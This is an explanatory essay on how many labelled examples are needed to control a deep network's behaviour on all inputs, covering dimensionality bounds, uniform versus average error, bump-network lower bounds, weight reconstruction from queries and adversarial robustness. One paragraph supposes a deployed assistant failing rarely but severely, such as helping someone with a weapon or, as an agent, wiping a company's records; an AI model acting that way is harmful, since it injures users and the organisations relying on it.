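# How many labelled examples it takes to control a deep network's behaviour on every input

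## What it means to fix a network's behaviour on every input

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers train one by collecting a finite list of inputs with the outputs they want, then running an algorithm that adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs match the list. The trained network also produces an output for every input not on the list, and its designers may care about those outputs just as much. Statisticians, approximation theorists and machine-learning researchers have studied how long the list must be for those outputs to be reliable. If the designers can assume nothing about the behaviour they want, the required length can grow exponentially with the number of values in each input. Yet networks trained on fairly short lists often do well on new inputs. The two findings are compatible because they concern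 different standards of success and different assumptions about what the network has to learn.

### The terms, on a small image classifier

CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour photographs, has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. A network trained on it sorts images into ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the input dimension, d, is 3,072 numbers. If every number runs from 0 to 1, the possible inputs fill a 3,072-dimensional cube.

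A labelled example is one image paired with the class the designers want for it. The target function is the rule from images to classes that they want the network to follow on every image. Nobody can write that rule down for cats, so the designers use examples. Most images in the cube look like television static, and the designers may never have considered which class is right for them. In practice the network computes a score for each class and picks the highest, so we can also define a target score for each class and measure how far the network's score is from it.

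Sample complexity is the number of labelled examples needed to reach a stated accuracy. In *Approximation of Functions*, a survey of how to recover functions from finitely many of their values, Krieg and Ullrich (2026) define it relative to a class of possible target functions and a way to measure error. It is the smallest number of examples with which some method can keep the error below a chosen ε for every function in the class. The class and the error measure can both greatly change this number, and much of the apparent disagreement about whether networks "need" exponentially many examples comes from leaving one of them unstated.

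Examples alone can't determine a function's output on inputs they don't include, so some assumption is needed. Domingos, in *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, considers a rule that gives yes or no for each setting of 100 yes-or-no variables. A million examples leave the answer unknown for 2^100 − 10^6 settings, and without further information no method of guessing those answers beats a coin flip. Every working learner therefore has an inductive bias, a preference for some functions over others that fit the same examples. Part of that bias comes from the parameterisation, the way the adjustable numbers determine the function. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so a cat on the left and a cat on the right produce similar internal signals. A network with a separate weight for every pixel doesn't have this similarity built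 in. Both networks can fit all 50,000 training images and still disagree about many others.

### Counting cells

If each axis of the input cube is divided into ten equal parts, a cube with one axis has ten cells, one with three has 1,000, and one with a hundred has 10^100. The image classifier's cube has 10^3,072. A designer who wanted one labelled example in each cell would need more examples than there are atoms in the universe well before the number of axes reached 100; *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) makes the same comparison. A coarser division is still impractical. Domingos points out that even with only two values per axis, a trillion examples cover a fraction of about 10^-18 of a 100-dimensional input space.

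It is sensible to want one example per cell if the only assumption about the target is that it changes gradually. Suppose the target score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, meaning that moving every input number by at most some amount changes the score by at most the same amount. An example at the centre of a cell then fixes the score throughout that cell to within 0.05. If a cell has no example, the data don't determine the score that precisely throughout it.

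Arranging the examples more cleverly does not help much either. Krieg and Ullrich prove that for this class of functions, any deterministic method needs at least (1/(8ε))^d examples to guarantee an error below ε, wherever it places them. For ε = 0.01, that is 12.5^d. The bound holds even if only the average error over the cube must be below ε. Researchers call growth that is at least exponential in d the curse of dimensionality.

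The count assumes that the labels of distant cells are unrelated, which is false for many targets. If the rule were "answer yes when the average brightness exceeds one half", a learner that considered only rules of that form would need a modest number of examples to determine the label of nearly every cell. Real inputs also occupy only a small part of the cube. Domingos notes that simple nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the label of the most similar training image, classify handwritten digits quite well even though every pixel adds a dimension, because images of digits occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images.

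### The convex hull

A second geometric argument starts from the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them; for pins on a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. An image lies in the hull of the training set if some weighted average of training images reproduces it exactly. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, call a prediction interpolation when the new input lies inside the hull and extrapolation when it lies outside. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used the same definition. Both papers conclude that in high dimensions new points tend to fall outside the hull, even when they come from the same source as the old ones, because most of a shape's volume is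 near its boundary.

*A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) cites a threshold of about 2.139^d for points drawn uniformly at random from a d-dimensional cube. With noticeably fewer points, their convex hull fills almost none of the cube, and with noticeably more, it fills almost all of it. At d = 100 the threshold is roughly 10^33 points. The threshold for a ball is higher and grows like d^(d/2), which is 10^100 at d = 100. Balestriero and colleagues give a much lower figure for the ball, 2^(d/2)/d, as the number of points beyond which a new input nearly always falls inside the hull. This part of their theorem is wrong, but correcting it strengthens their conclusion.

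Real images behave in much the same way. Balestriero and colleagues passed CIFAR images through ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on a larger collection, and kept a random subset of the 512 numbers it computes for each image. With 10 numbers, 92% of the test images lay in the hull of the training images. With 20 the share was 21%, and with 30 it was zero. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that every test image in standard classification tasks lay outside the hull, both in the full pixel space and in the features that networks learn.

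So a classifier that labels most test images correctly does so outside the hull, and its success can't be explained by the test images being surrounded by training examples. This doesn't mean the classifier can be trusted everywhere outside the hull, because the test images came from the same source as the training images and resemble them. Learning also doesn't always require the exponential number of points needed for the hull to fill the cube. If the target is linear in 3,072 inputs, 3,073 examples in general position determine it everywhere, even though their hull fills a negligible fraction of the cube. And a learner can fail well inside the hull if the target fluctuates between two neighbouring examples.

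Whether a test image lies inside the training hull also depends on the coordinates used. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, trained small classifiers on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, then used a second network to compress the 128 numbers in each classifier's last hidden layer. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in those coordinates nearly all test images lay inside the training hull. With 16 numbers, about half did. In that case, distance to the nearest training image predicted whether the classifier would be right more reliably than hull membership did, except for some of the weaker CIFAR-10 networks under some measures of distance.

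*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that both sides are probably right, since most predictions are extrapolation by the hull definition but close to interpolation along the curved, lower-dimensional surface on which the data lie. That seems fair, but it makes the hull of little use for working out how many examples a designer needs. Distance from the training data is more useful for that.

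### Four things "right" can mean

A designer who asks for a classifier that behaves correctly might be asking for any of the following.

- Right on average. The classifier mislabels at most a stated share of new images from the training distribution, the probability distribution that produced the training images.
- Right near the training data. It gives the correct class to every image within a small stated distance of a training image. An image that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that the network gets it wrong is an adversarial example.
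- Right everywhere in a region. It is correct at every point of, say, the whole cube. Here the relevant measure is the uniform error, the largest error at any input in the region.
- Right outside the region sampled. A classifier trained only on daylight photographs also handles photographs taken at night.

A network can have a low average error and still be badly wrong on some inputs. The altered images around a training photograph may have almost no probability under the training distribution, so a network can fail on all of them with almost no effect on its average error. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network with a single input number on 1,000 evenly distributed samples of a wavy curve. Its average error was 0.0028 and its largest error was 0.19, nearly seventy times as much. The number of examples needed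 can differ even more sharply. For targets that are themselves ReLU networks (functions built from linear pieces), they prove that keeping the largest error small can take exponentially many examples in the input dimension d, while a polynomial number is enough to keep the average error small.

### A bound without the input dimension

The cheapness of the average has a short proof, which Domingos gives in full. Let H be a finite class of functions that contains the target, and let the learner return some function in H that fits all m training examples. Call a function bad if it errs on more than a share ε of inputs from the training distribution. A given bad function agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad functions, so the probability that any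 of them survives all m examples is below |H| e^(−εm). To push this below a chosen δ, it is enough to take

m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Suppose H has 2^1000 members, as many as 1,000 bits can describe. Then ln|H| is about 693. For 1% error and 99% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.01, ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, and m is roughly 70,000. This number doesn't depend on d, so it is the same whether the images have three pixels or three million.

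The required number of examples can still grow exponentially with d through |H|. There are 2^(2^d) yes-or-no functions of d yes-or-no variables, so ln|H| is proportional to 2^d for a learner that rules none of them out. The formula is also very loose for realistic classes. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each can represent up to 2^32,000,000 functions, for which the formula gives about 2.2 billion examples. Networks of that size do well on CIFAR-10 with only 50,000 training examples. The formula is loose because its proof covers every learner that fits the data, including one that picks the worst function that fits, so it doesn't account for a helpful inductive bias.

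For a designer who cares about every input, it matters more that the remaining 1% of errors may lie anywhere. They could be scattered over all ten classes, or include every white cat on snow, if such pictures make up less than 1% of the distribution. The average error excludes images that the training distribution never produces, so it could be zero even if the classifier were wrong on every one of them. Domingos observes that learners can draw very different boundaries between classes and still agree wherever there are many training examples.

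Reducing ε helps only up to a point. In the case just worked, an error rate of one in a million requires about 700 million examples. To cover every image, ε would have to be smaller than the probability of the least likely image. With 256 levels per colour value, there are about 10^7,398 possible images. If all were equally likely, the formula would require more examples than there are images.

This matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their designers intend, because training covers only a small part of the inputs a deployed system may receive. Users make requests that no trainer foresaw, and some deliberately search for inputs that make the system misbehave, so opponents partly control the input distribution. Berner and colleagues give face recognition for logging in as a case where good average accuracy is not enough. Even rare failures add up at scale. An assistant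 that handles 100 million requests a day and fails on one in a million fails a hundred times a day. Few people will mind a wrong date, but even one failure may be too many if the assistant helps someone with a weapon or, acting as an agent, wipes a company's records. Designers might settle for ruling out a few severe kinds of failure, which is a weaker demand than matching the target function everywhere. Only experiments can determine how many examples that takes in real language models.

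## Proofs that covering every input takes exponentially many examples

Krieg and Ullrich's lower bound applies to the class of all functions that change gradually, including many that no network of reasonable size could compute. Berner and colleagues' theorem on uniform error shows that the number of examples needed can still grow exponentially when the target is known to be something simple, such as a ReLU network with a few hundred units.

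### A bump between the examples

Cutting each axis of the input cube in half gives 2^d cells, which is 1,024 at d = 10 and 1,073,741,824 at d = 30. A billion labelled examples at d = 30 therefore leave at least 73 million cells empty. If the target is zero everywhere except in one of those empty cells, where it rises to 1 at the centre, all billion labels are zero.

A small ReLU network can compute this target. With a single input t, three units are enough to make a triangular hat that has height 1 at a point y and falls to zero at distance w on either side:

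h(t) = [ReLU(t − y + w) − 2·ReLU(t − y) + ReLU(t − y − w)] / w.

The first unit starts an upward slope at y − w, the second turns it downward at y, and the third flattens it at y + w. With d inputs, the network computes one hat for each coordinate, each with its own centre, and combines them:

b(x) = ReLU(h₁(x₁) + … + h_d(x_d) − (d − 1)).

Every hat equals 1 at the centre, so b is 1 there. If any coordinate is w or more from its centre, its hat is zero, the others add up to at most d − 1, and b is zero. The bump therefore fits inside a cube of side 2w. When w = 1/4, it fills one of the cells made by halving the input cube along every axis. For d = 30, the network needs 90 units in its first hidden layer and one in its second, with fewer than 300 non-zero weights and biases.

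A training algorithm can't recover this target from a billion labels that are all zero. The zero function, b and −b would all produce those labels, so the algorithm returns the same function in all three cases. If that function has the value v at the centre of the bump, its error there is |v − 1| when the target is b and |v + 1| when the target is −b. At least one of these errors is 1 or more, and better optimisation or more computing power can't change that.

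Such targets can occur in practice. A lock that opens for only one 30-bit code follows a rule of this form, and examples of wrong codes reveal almost nothing about the right one.

### The theorem

Berner and colleagues turn this argument into a general bound by using a finer grid. They divide the cube into more cells than there are examples, then place a bump narrow enough to fit in one cell inside an empty one. They then have to work out how tall such a narrow bump can be. If weights could be arbitrarily large, a bump of any height would fit into any cell, and no finite number of examples would be enough, so their theorem limits the weights.

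Let the class of possible targets contain every ReLU network with d inputs between 0 and 1, one output, L layers, at most 3d units per hidden layer, and weights and biases that respect a size limit c. Suppose some method recovers every target in the class with uniform error at most ε from m exact labels. Then

m ≥ (Ω / 32d)^d · ε^(−d).

Ω grows with the steepness that the size limit allows. If c limits each weight and bias separately, Ω is c^L · (3d)^(L−1) / 48. If c instead limits the norm of each layer, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared weights, Ω is only c^L / 48. The first value is larger because a layer can copy a signal to 3d units, and the next layer can add up the copies with weight c, which multiplies the signal by 3dc. A limit on the norm applies to all of a layer's weights together, so each layer multiplies the signal by at most c.

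Berner and colleagues' example has d = 15, c = 2, L = 7 and ε = 1/1024. With 45 units in each hidden layer, the network has 11,116 parameters. If the limit applies to each weight separately, Ω is about 2.2 × 10^10. Dividing Ω by 32d = 480 and by ε gives 4.7 × 10^10, and raising that to the 15th power gives about 10^160 examples, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. The University of Vienna's *Robustness and Accuracy of Deep Learning Algorithms*, a summary of the group's research, makes the same comparison for a network with fewer than 15,000 parameters.

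If the limit applies to the norm of each layer, the bound for the same example falls to about 2 × 10^11 examples, which is still a lot for a function of 15 numbers. However, this version of the bound is useful only at fine accuracy. At ε = 0.01, the number raised to the 15th power is 0.56, so the bound is less than one example. A norm limit of 2 is also strict. The usual random starting weights for ReLU networks give a 45-by-45 layer a norm of about 9.5, and with c = 9.5 the bound at ε = 1/1024 rises to about 10^82.

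### Choosing the examples differently

The bound also applies to methods that choose each new input after seeing the earlier labels. As long as every label is zero, such a method picks the same inputs it would pick if the target were zero everywhere. Those m inputs lie in at most m cells, so the method misses a bump in any other cell.

Choosing the examples at random doesn't help either. If the cube is divided into 4m cells and the bump is placed in one of them at random, a method that examines m inputs finds the bump with probability at most 1/4, however it chooses them. This bound is an average over the cells, so for at least one cell the method misses the bump with probability at least 3/4. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, draws its examples in random order and gets information about the target only from their labels, so the theorem also applies to it.

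### How close the bound is to the truth

Berner and colleagues also derive an upper bound, which uses the Lipschitz constant. Suppose again that c limits each weight separately. If every input number moves by at most some amount, a first-layer unit moves by at most cd times that amount, and each later layer multiplies the change by at most 3dc. The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most

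Λ = c^L · d · (3d)^(L−1).

As in the earlier cell count, the method uses one example at the centre of each cell. Here, cells of side 2ε/Λ keep every error to at most ε, so the method needs about (Λ/2ε)^d examples, or 10^239 in the example above.

The upper and lower bounds both grow as ε^(−d) as the permitted error ε shrinks. Each bound is a number raised to the power d, and that number is 768d² times larger in the upper bound. At d = 15 this factor is 172,800, and raising it to the 15th power separates the lower bound of 10^160 examples from the upper bound of 10^239. The true requirement lies between them, and even the lower bound is more examples than anyone could collect.

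If each of the 15 numbers in an input is digital and can take 256 values, there are about 10^36 possible inputs, so at most that many examples are needed. The figure of 10^160 is larger because it treats the numbers as continuous and allows for bumps only about 10^-11 wide. But a network in the same class can still form a bump around a single digital input, so a guarantee would require a label for essentially every one of the 10^36. The count therefore still grows exponentially, as 256^d.

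### Why the average is so much cheaper

A bump that makes the uniform error large has little effect on the average error. In a cube with 4m cells, the bump occupies at most 1/(4m) of the volume. An algorithm that outputs zero everywhere therefore has an average error below h/(4m), where h is the bump's height. With more examples, the bump must fit in a smaller cell, and its contribution to the average error shrinks in proportion.

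The root-mean-square error counts large errors more heavily, but it also falls at least as fast as 1/√m in this case. Statistical learning theory gives similar rates for much more general targets, and the polynomial count for ReLU networks follows from these rates if the depth and the limit on the weights are fixed.

Berner and colleagues compared the largest and average errors of networks in 8,640 training runs. In each run, they trained a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network, so a network could compute the target exactly and the labels contained no mistakes. The students' largest errors still stayed well above their average errors across the training settings. Such measurements can only understate the uniform error, which is the largest error over all inputs, because experimenters can check only some of the inputs.

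These runs don't confirm the theorem directly. The teachers weren't bumps designed to evade the training examples, so part of the gap may come from the training method.

### The theory-to-practice gap

Grohs and Voigtlaender earlier proved a version of this theorem about rates instead of definite numbers, in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (2021). They studied functions that small networks approximate well, meaning that for every n, some ReLU network with at most n non-zero weights comes within n^(−α) of the function at every input. A larger α means the error falls faster as the network grows.

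They then worked out how quickly the best possible method can reduce the uniform error as the number of examples m grows. For networks with at most L layers, where L is at least 3, and a fixed limit on each weight, the error falls as m^(−β), with

β = (1/d) · α / (⌊L/2⌋ + α),

where ⌊L/2⌋ is half of L, rounded down. However large α is, β stays below 1/d. Take d = 15, L = 3 and α = 9, for which β is 0.06. A network with 29% more weights can approximate the function ten times as closely, but finding such an approximation from examples can take about 5 × 10^16 times as many of them. If the depth has no limit, β is zero.

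Adcock and Dexter had seen a milder form of this in experiments, where trained networks were less accurate than approximation theory predicted, which they called the theory-to-practice gap. Polynomials have no such gap. A polynomial of degree five in 15 variables has 15,504 coefficients, and the same number of suitably placed examples determines all of them. This works because a polynomial that is zero throughout even a small region is zero everywhere, whereas a ReLU network can be zero in nearly all of the cube and still rise steeply in the rest.

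For the root-mean-square error, Grohs and Voigtlaender found that β can come close to 1/2 when α is large, whatever the input dimension. They also proved that β cannot exceed 3/2. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025) lowered this limit to 1/2 + 1/d in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*. At d = 100 the limit is 0.51, so reducing the error tenfold takes roughly a hundred times as many examples, even for functions that small networks approximate extremely well.

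Grohs and Voigtlaender conclude that weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small, doesn't remove the gap. That is true of the rate, which describes what happens as ε approaches zero. But the rate leaves out the constant in front of m^(−β), so it doesn't show how much small weights matter at a fixed accuracy. They can make a large difference, because Ω contains the factor c^L. With a norm limit of 1 and d = 15, the theorem of Berner and colleagues gives no useful lower bound on the number of examples until ε falls below about 0.00004.

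### Smooth networks and other architectures

The bump proof relies on ReLU units, which can output exactly zero over a whole region. Many networks use smooth units instead, such as tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Like a polynomial, a tanh network can't be zero throughout a region unless it is zero everywhere. A bump built from tanh units therefore has a small nonzero tail, which exact labels would reveal.

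Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision*, extended the argument by assuming that the computer rounds any value below some threshold to zero. Their network first forms a broad bump that is positive near its centre and negative farther away. It then repeatedly applies tanh(ax), with a greater than 1. Each application pushes positive values towards a fixed positive number and negative values towards the corresponding negative number, so the bump gets steeper and its top flatter. A final shift moves the negative part almost exactly to zero. After enough layers, the remaining tail is below the threshold, and the rest of the proof works as before.

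One example is a class of networks with 15 inputs, 12 layers, 45 units per layer, a limit of 2 on each weight and a threshold of 10^-69. Any method that uses up to 10^71 examples has a uniform error of at least 0.49 for some network in the class. Two such networks can differ by only 2 × 10^-69 at every sampled input but by about 0.5 at some other input.

The threshold in this case is much coarser than the smallest number that ordinary 64-bit arithmetic can represent, which is about 10^-324. With a threshold of 10^-306, the case covers only up to 10^13 labelled examples. But Grohs and Trödler point out that the network can add a constant of around 1 to its output. Rounding then erases differences below about 10^-16, and the bound becomes much stronger again. Labels from people or measuring instruments are far less precise than that, so the rounding assumption is mild in practice.

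Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner extended the gap to neural operators, which are networks that take an entire function as input, such as the temperature at every point of a metal plate, and output another function. The result is stronger here because a function has infinitely many degrees of freedom. Over suitable sets of input functions, no method can guarantee that the uniform error falls as any fixed power of the number of examples. Neither extension covers transformers, the networks behind current language models, which read sequences of discrete tokens instead of points in a cube.

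### Recovering typical networks from queries

The theorems concern the worst network in a class, and most networks may be much easier to recover. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) shows how to reconstruct many ReLU networks, including their weights, from their outputs on chosen inputs. The reconstruction is exact up to changes that don't affect the function, such as reordering the units in a layer. The weights determine the network's output on every input, so for these networks the method achieves what the theorems rule out for the class as a whole.

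Their method uses the linear pieces of a ReLU network. Two neighbouring pieces meet where some unit switches on or off. For a unit in the first layer, the switching points form a plane through the input space (a hyperplane when there are more than three inputs). For a unit in a later layer, they form a surface that bends wherever it crosses the surface of a unit in an earlier layer.

The algorithm queries the network along long random lines and locates the points where the slope changes. Around each point, it queries nearby inputs to fit a plane to the surface where the slope changes, then checks whether the surface still follows that plane far away. If so, the surface belongs to a first-layer unit, and the plane's equation gives that unit's weights up to a scale factor and a sign. To recover deeper layers, the algorithm follows a surface to the places where it crosses the surfaces of the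 layer below. How much the surface bends at a crossing gives the weight that connects the two units.

Rolnick and Körding expect the number of queries for the first layer to grow in proportion to the product of the number of inputs, the total number of units and the logarithm of the first layer's width. For the 11,116-parameter network above, that product is about 15,000. For deeper layers, the number of queries can grow linearly with the number of parameters if the surfaces cross in convenient places.

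They tried the algorithm on small networks, some with random weights and some trained to classify handwritten digits or to memorise 1,000 random points. It recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers very accurately. It also recovered the second layer of two-layer networks, except for a small fraction of the weights.

The figures of about 15,000 queries and 10^160 examples can both be correct because Rolnick and Körding make assumptions that a bump network violates. They assume that the output's slope changes at every surface where a unit switches on or off, and that the surfaces of connected units cross. Outside the bump, the first-layer units still switch on and off, but the output stays at zero, so queries there give no information about those units. The surface of the bump's final unit is closed, and Rolnick and Körding note that such surfaces may be hard to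 find by searching along random lines.

Their theorem also excludes a set of networks with zero volume in weight space, but this set doesn't include all bump networks. If the network subtracts slightly more than d − 1 before the final ReLU, small changes to any of its weights leave the output flat everywhere in the cube outside the bump. Bump networks therefore occupy some volume in weight space, though perhaps very little. Whether designers need to worry about them depends on how often the behaviour they want has rare and sharp exceptions.

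In *Stable Recovery of Entangled Weights* (2021), Fiedler, Fornasier and colleagues obtained a similar result for smooth networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. They estimate the network's second derivatives at inputs clustered around one point. These derivatives are sums of simple matrices, each containing a mixture of one unit's weights and those of earlier layers. Fiedler and colleagues prove that, for generic networks, an algorithm can extract the mixtures from a number of examples proportional to D²m, where D is the input dimension and m the number of units. If D is 50 and m is 100, D²m is 250,000.

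The proof covers only the recovery of the mixtures. To reconstruct the complete network, Fiedler and colleagues assign each mixture to a layer using rules of thumb, which work for up to three layers, and fit the remaining parameters by gradient descent. In their experiments, this produced networks that were close to the original at every input. Ordinary training from scratch reached a low mean-squared error on the same kind of task, but its uniform error levelled off at a relatively large value. For these targets, the shortfall came from the training method, not from a lack of information.

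Designers can seldom use either method to specify behaviour. Both methods choose their own inputs and need numerical outputs that are correct to many digits. Rolnick and Körding say that theirs fails when noise is added to the outputs. Both methods also assume that a network of a known kind computes the target exactly. Someone who labels photographs picks one of ten classes, such as cat or ship, for each image, and no known network generates those labels.

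### When the examples suffice but the computation does not

A second group of results concerns computing time. Here the examples contain enough information to identify the target, at least well enough for a small average error, but no efficient algorithm can extract that information.

A parity function has a secret subset of d yes-or-no inputs, and its label is 1 if an odd number of the inputs in that subset are "yes". There are 2^d such functions, so by the formula for finite classes in the previous section, about 7,400 examples are enough at d = 100 for 1% error with 99% confidence. Yet if the subset has more than one member, no single input is correlated with the label, and neither is any combination that leaves out part of the subset, so an algorithm that looks for partial clues finds none.

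Researchers make this precise with statistical queries. A statistical-query algorithm learns from queries instead of individual examples. Each query returns an average over the distribution, such as the average of the label times the first input, accurate only to within a tolerance. Many training methods, including gradient descent with noise, work this way, or nearly so, because each step depends on an average over examples. Statistical-query algorithms need exponentially many queries to learn parities.

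Chen, Gollakota and colleagues extended this to ReLU networks with two hidden layers and inputs from a bell-curve distribution in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022). They turned each parity function into a network that behaves like it on most inputs and outputs exactly zero on inputs too close to the border between "yes" and "no". To reach a small average error, a statistical-query algorithm needs either a number of queries that grows faster than any power of d or extremely precise answers. This holds even though the labels contain no errors.

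Even shallower networks can be hard to learn. In *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020) proved a statistical-query lower bound for networks with a single hidden layer of k units and randomly noisy labels. The bound grows as d to a power proportional to k. If all the output weights are positive, however, their algorithm runs in polynomial time for up to about √(log d) units. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (2020) contains related bounds for gradient descent.

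Other kinds of algorithm can sometimes avoid these limits. Parity with error-free labels, for example, is a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve easily from little more than d examples. Chen and colleagues therefore also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all two-hidden-layer ReLU networks of moderate size to a small average error, assuming that learning with rounding, a problem used in cryptography, is hard to solve.

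They also considered algorithms that can request the label of any input, as Rolnick and Körding's does. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm of this kind can learn all ReLU networks above a certain fixed depth, even to a small constant average error. The hard networks compute functions that look random to anyone without a secret key. Rolnick and Körding's method must therefore fail on some networks for a reason unrelated to narrow bumps.

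Unlimited computing power would remove these obstacles. A learner could search all the networks in the class for one that fits the examples, and a polynomial number of examples would then be enough for a small average error. But the learner still could not detect a bump that contains none of the examples.

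## Proofs about inputs close to the training data

A bump that contains no examples may also be far from any input the classifier will ever receive. Designers could therefore require the classifier to be right only within a small distance of natural inputs, meaning those the training distribution produces, rather than across the whole cube. For photographs, the distance might be 8 brightness levels out of 255 in each colour value, a change people barely notice.

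The robust error of a classifier is the probability that the classifier gets at least one point wrong within the permitted distance of a new natural input. It averages over natural inputs but takes the worst case around each one, so it lies between the average error and the uniform error.

### Two definitions of robust error

The points within the permitted distance of an input form a ball around it. Researchers disagree about what "wrong" should mean at a point z in the ball around a natural input x. Let h be the classifier and c the target function. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks*, distinguish two versions:

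- Constant in the ball: z is an error if h(z) ≠ c(x). The classifier must give the whole ball the label of the natural input at its centre.
- Exact in the ball: z is an error if h(z) ≠ c(z). The classifier must give each point its own correct label.

Suppose an input is a number between 0 and 1, natural inputs are all below 0.3 or above 0.7, and an adversary can move an input by up to 0.15. The target answers "yes" from 0.4 upwards, and the classifier answers "yes" from 0.5 upwards. The adversary can't raise a low input above 0.45 or lower a high one below 0.55, so it can never change the classifier's answer, and the classifier's constant-in-the-ball error is zero. But the adversary can move 0.29 to 0.42, where the target answers "yes" and the classifier answers "no", which is an error under the exact-in-the-ball definition. The target's own exact-in-the-ball error is always zero, but its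 answer changes between 0.29 and 0.42, which is an error under the constant-in-the-ball definition.

If the target switched at 0.5 instead, the two definitions would agree. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, point out that the definitions agree whenever small changes to an input don't change its correct label, as is usually the case for photographs and voice recordings. This is less clear for handwritten digits, and Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, shows examples that a small change could turn into an 8.

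The definitions differ more as the ball grows. If the adversary can replace an input with any other, only a classifier that always gives the same answer can be constant in the ball. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) observe in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that a single labelled example is then enough to choose the answer. Under the exact definition, the classifier must match the target on every input to withstand the same adversary.

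### A model with bell-curve noise

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) worked out how many labelled examples constant-in-the-ball robustness requires in a model with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is x = yθ + noise, where θ is an unknown list of d numbers, each about 1 in size. The noise in each number follows a bell curve whose standard deviation σ is proportional to d^(1/4). For example, if d = 3,072 and σ = d^(1/4)/2, then σ is about 3.7. The class is hard to tell from a single number at that noise level, but it can be identified almost perfectly from all 3,072 together.

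One labelled example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner sets w = yx and classifies a new input by the sign of the score w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. For a new input of class +1, the score averages d and has a standard deviation of about 0.27d, so the classifier misclassifies about one input in 10,000.

An adversary who can move every number in the input by up to r can lower that score by r times the sum of the |w_i|. Each w_i is mostly noise, and the average |w_i| is about 3.1. With r = 1/4, the adversary therefore removes about 0.77d from the score, and the classifier errs on roughly one input in five. If the learner averages yx over more examples, the noise in w shrinks and the |w_i| fall towards 1, which weakens the attack. To make the noise small compared with θ, the learner needs a number of examples proportional to σ², which is proportional to √d.

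Schmidt and colleagues prove that when r is between (1/4)d^(−1/4) and 1/4, a constant times r²√d examples are enough for 1% robust error. With fewer than another constant times r²√d / ln d examples, every learner has a robust error of nearly one half, about the same as a classifier that always gives the same answer. At d = 3,072, √d is about 55, so robust accuracy requires about 55 times as many examples as ordinary accuracy, ignoring constants, r² and the logarithm.

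The omitted factors matter at this size. With r = 1/4, r²√d is only 3.5, and the lower bound doesn't rule out success with one example. In the case just worked out, averaging four examples brings the robust error well below 0.1%. The theorem shows that the gap grows without limit as d grows, but not that a classifier of small photographs needs 55 times as many examples.

The lower bound applies to every learner because it depends only on the information in the examples. Suppose each entry of θ is drawn from a standard bell curve. After m examples, the best estimate of θ is θ̂, with the same uncertainty in every entry. To anyone who has seen only those examples, new inputs of classes +1 and −1 form identical bell-curve clouds centred on θ̂ and −θ̂ respectively. If no entry of θ̂ is larger than r in magnitude, the adversary can subtract θ̂ from every positive input and add it to every negative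 one. Both clouds are then centred on zero, so no classifier can do better than random guessing.

The entries of θ̂ have a typical size of √(m/(σ² + m)), and the largest is about √(2 ln d) times as big. The largest entry stays below r as long as m is less than roughly r²σ²/(2 ln d). Since σ² is proportional to √d, this gives the bound. The adversary doesn't need to know which classifier the learner chose, because the same shift works against every classifier the learner could choose.

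The gap also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, Schmidt and colleagues make every number in an input +1 or −1, with each slightly more likely than not to match the pattern for its class. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers need on the order of √d, up to logarithms, to be robust. But a classifier that first replaces each number with its sign undoes any change smaller than 1, so it is robust after one example. A similar step helped networks on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but made no clear difference on CIFAR-10.

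### Replacing labels with unlabelled inputs

In the bell-curve model, the learner needs more examples to estimate θ accurately, and most of the information about θ is in the inputs. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) adjusts the noise so that K labelled examples are enough for modest ordinary accuracy. Robust accuracy then takes on the order of K·r²√(d/K) examples, up to a logarithmic factor, but the paper proves that only K of them need labels.

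The method is self-training. The learner trains a first classifier on the K labelled examples, uses it to guess labels for the unlabelled inputs, and averages those inputs, each multiplied by its guessed label. Wrong guesses cancel some of the right ones, but as long as clearly more than half are right, the average still points along θ. It is shorter than θ, which doesn't matter because only its direction affects the classifier. The noise averages out as the number of unlabelled inputs grows. The proof requires 72 times as many unlabelled inputs as the corresponding guarantee requires labelled ones, though much of that factor may come from the method of proof.

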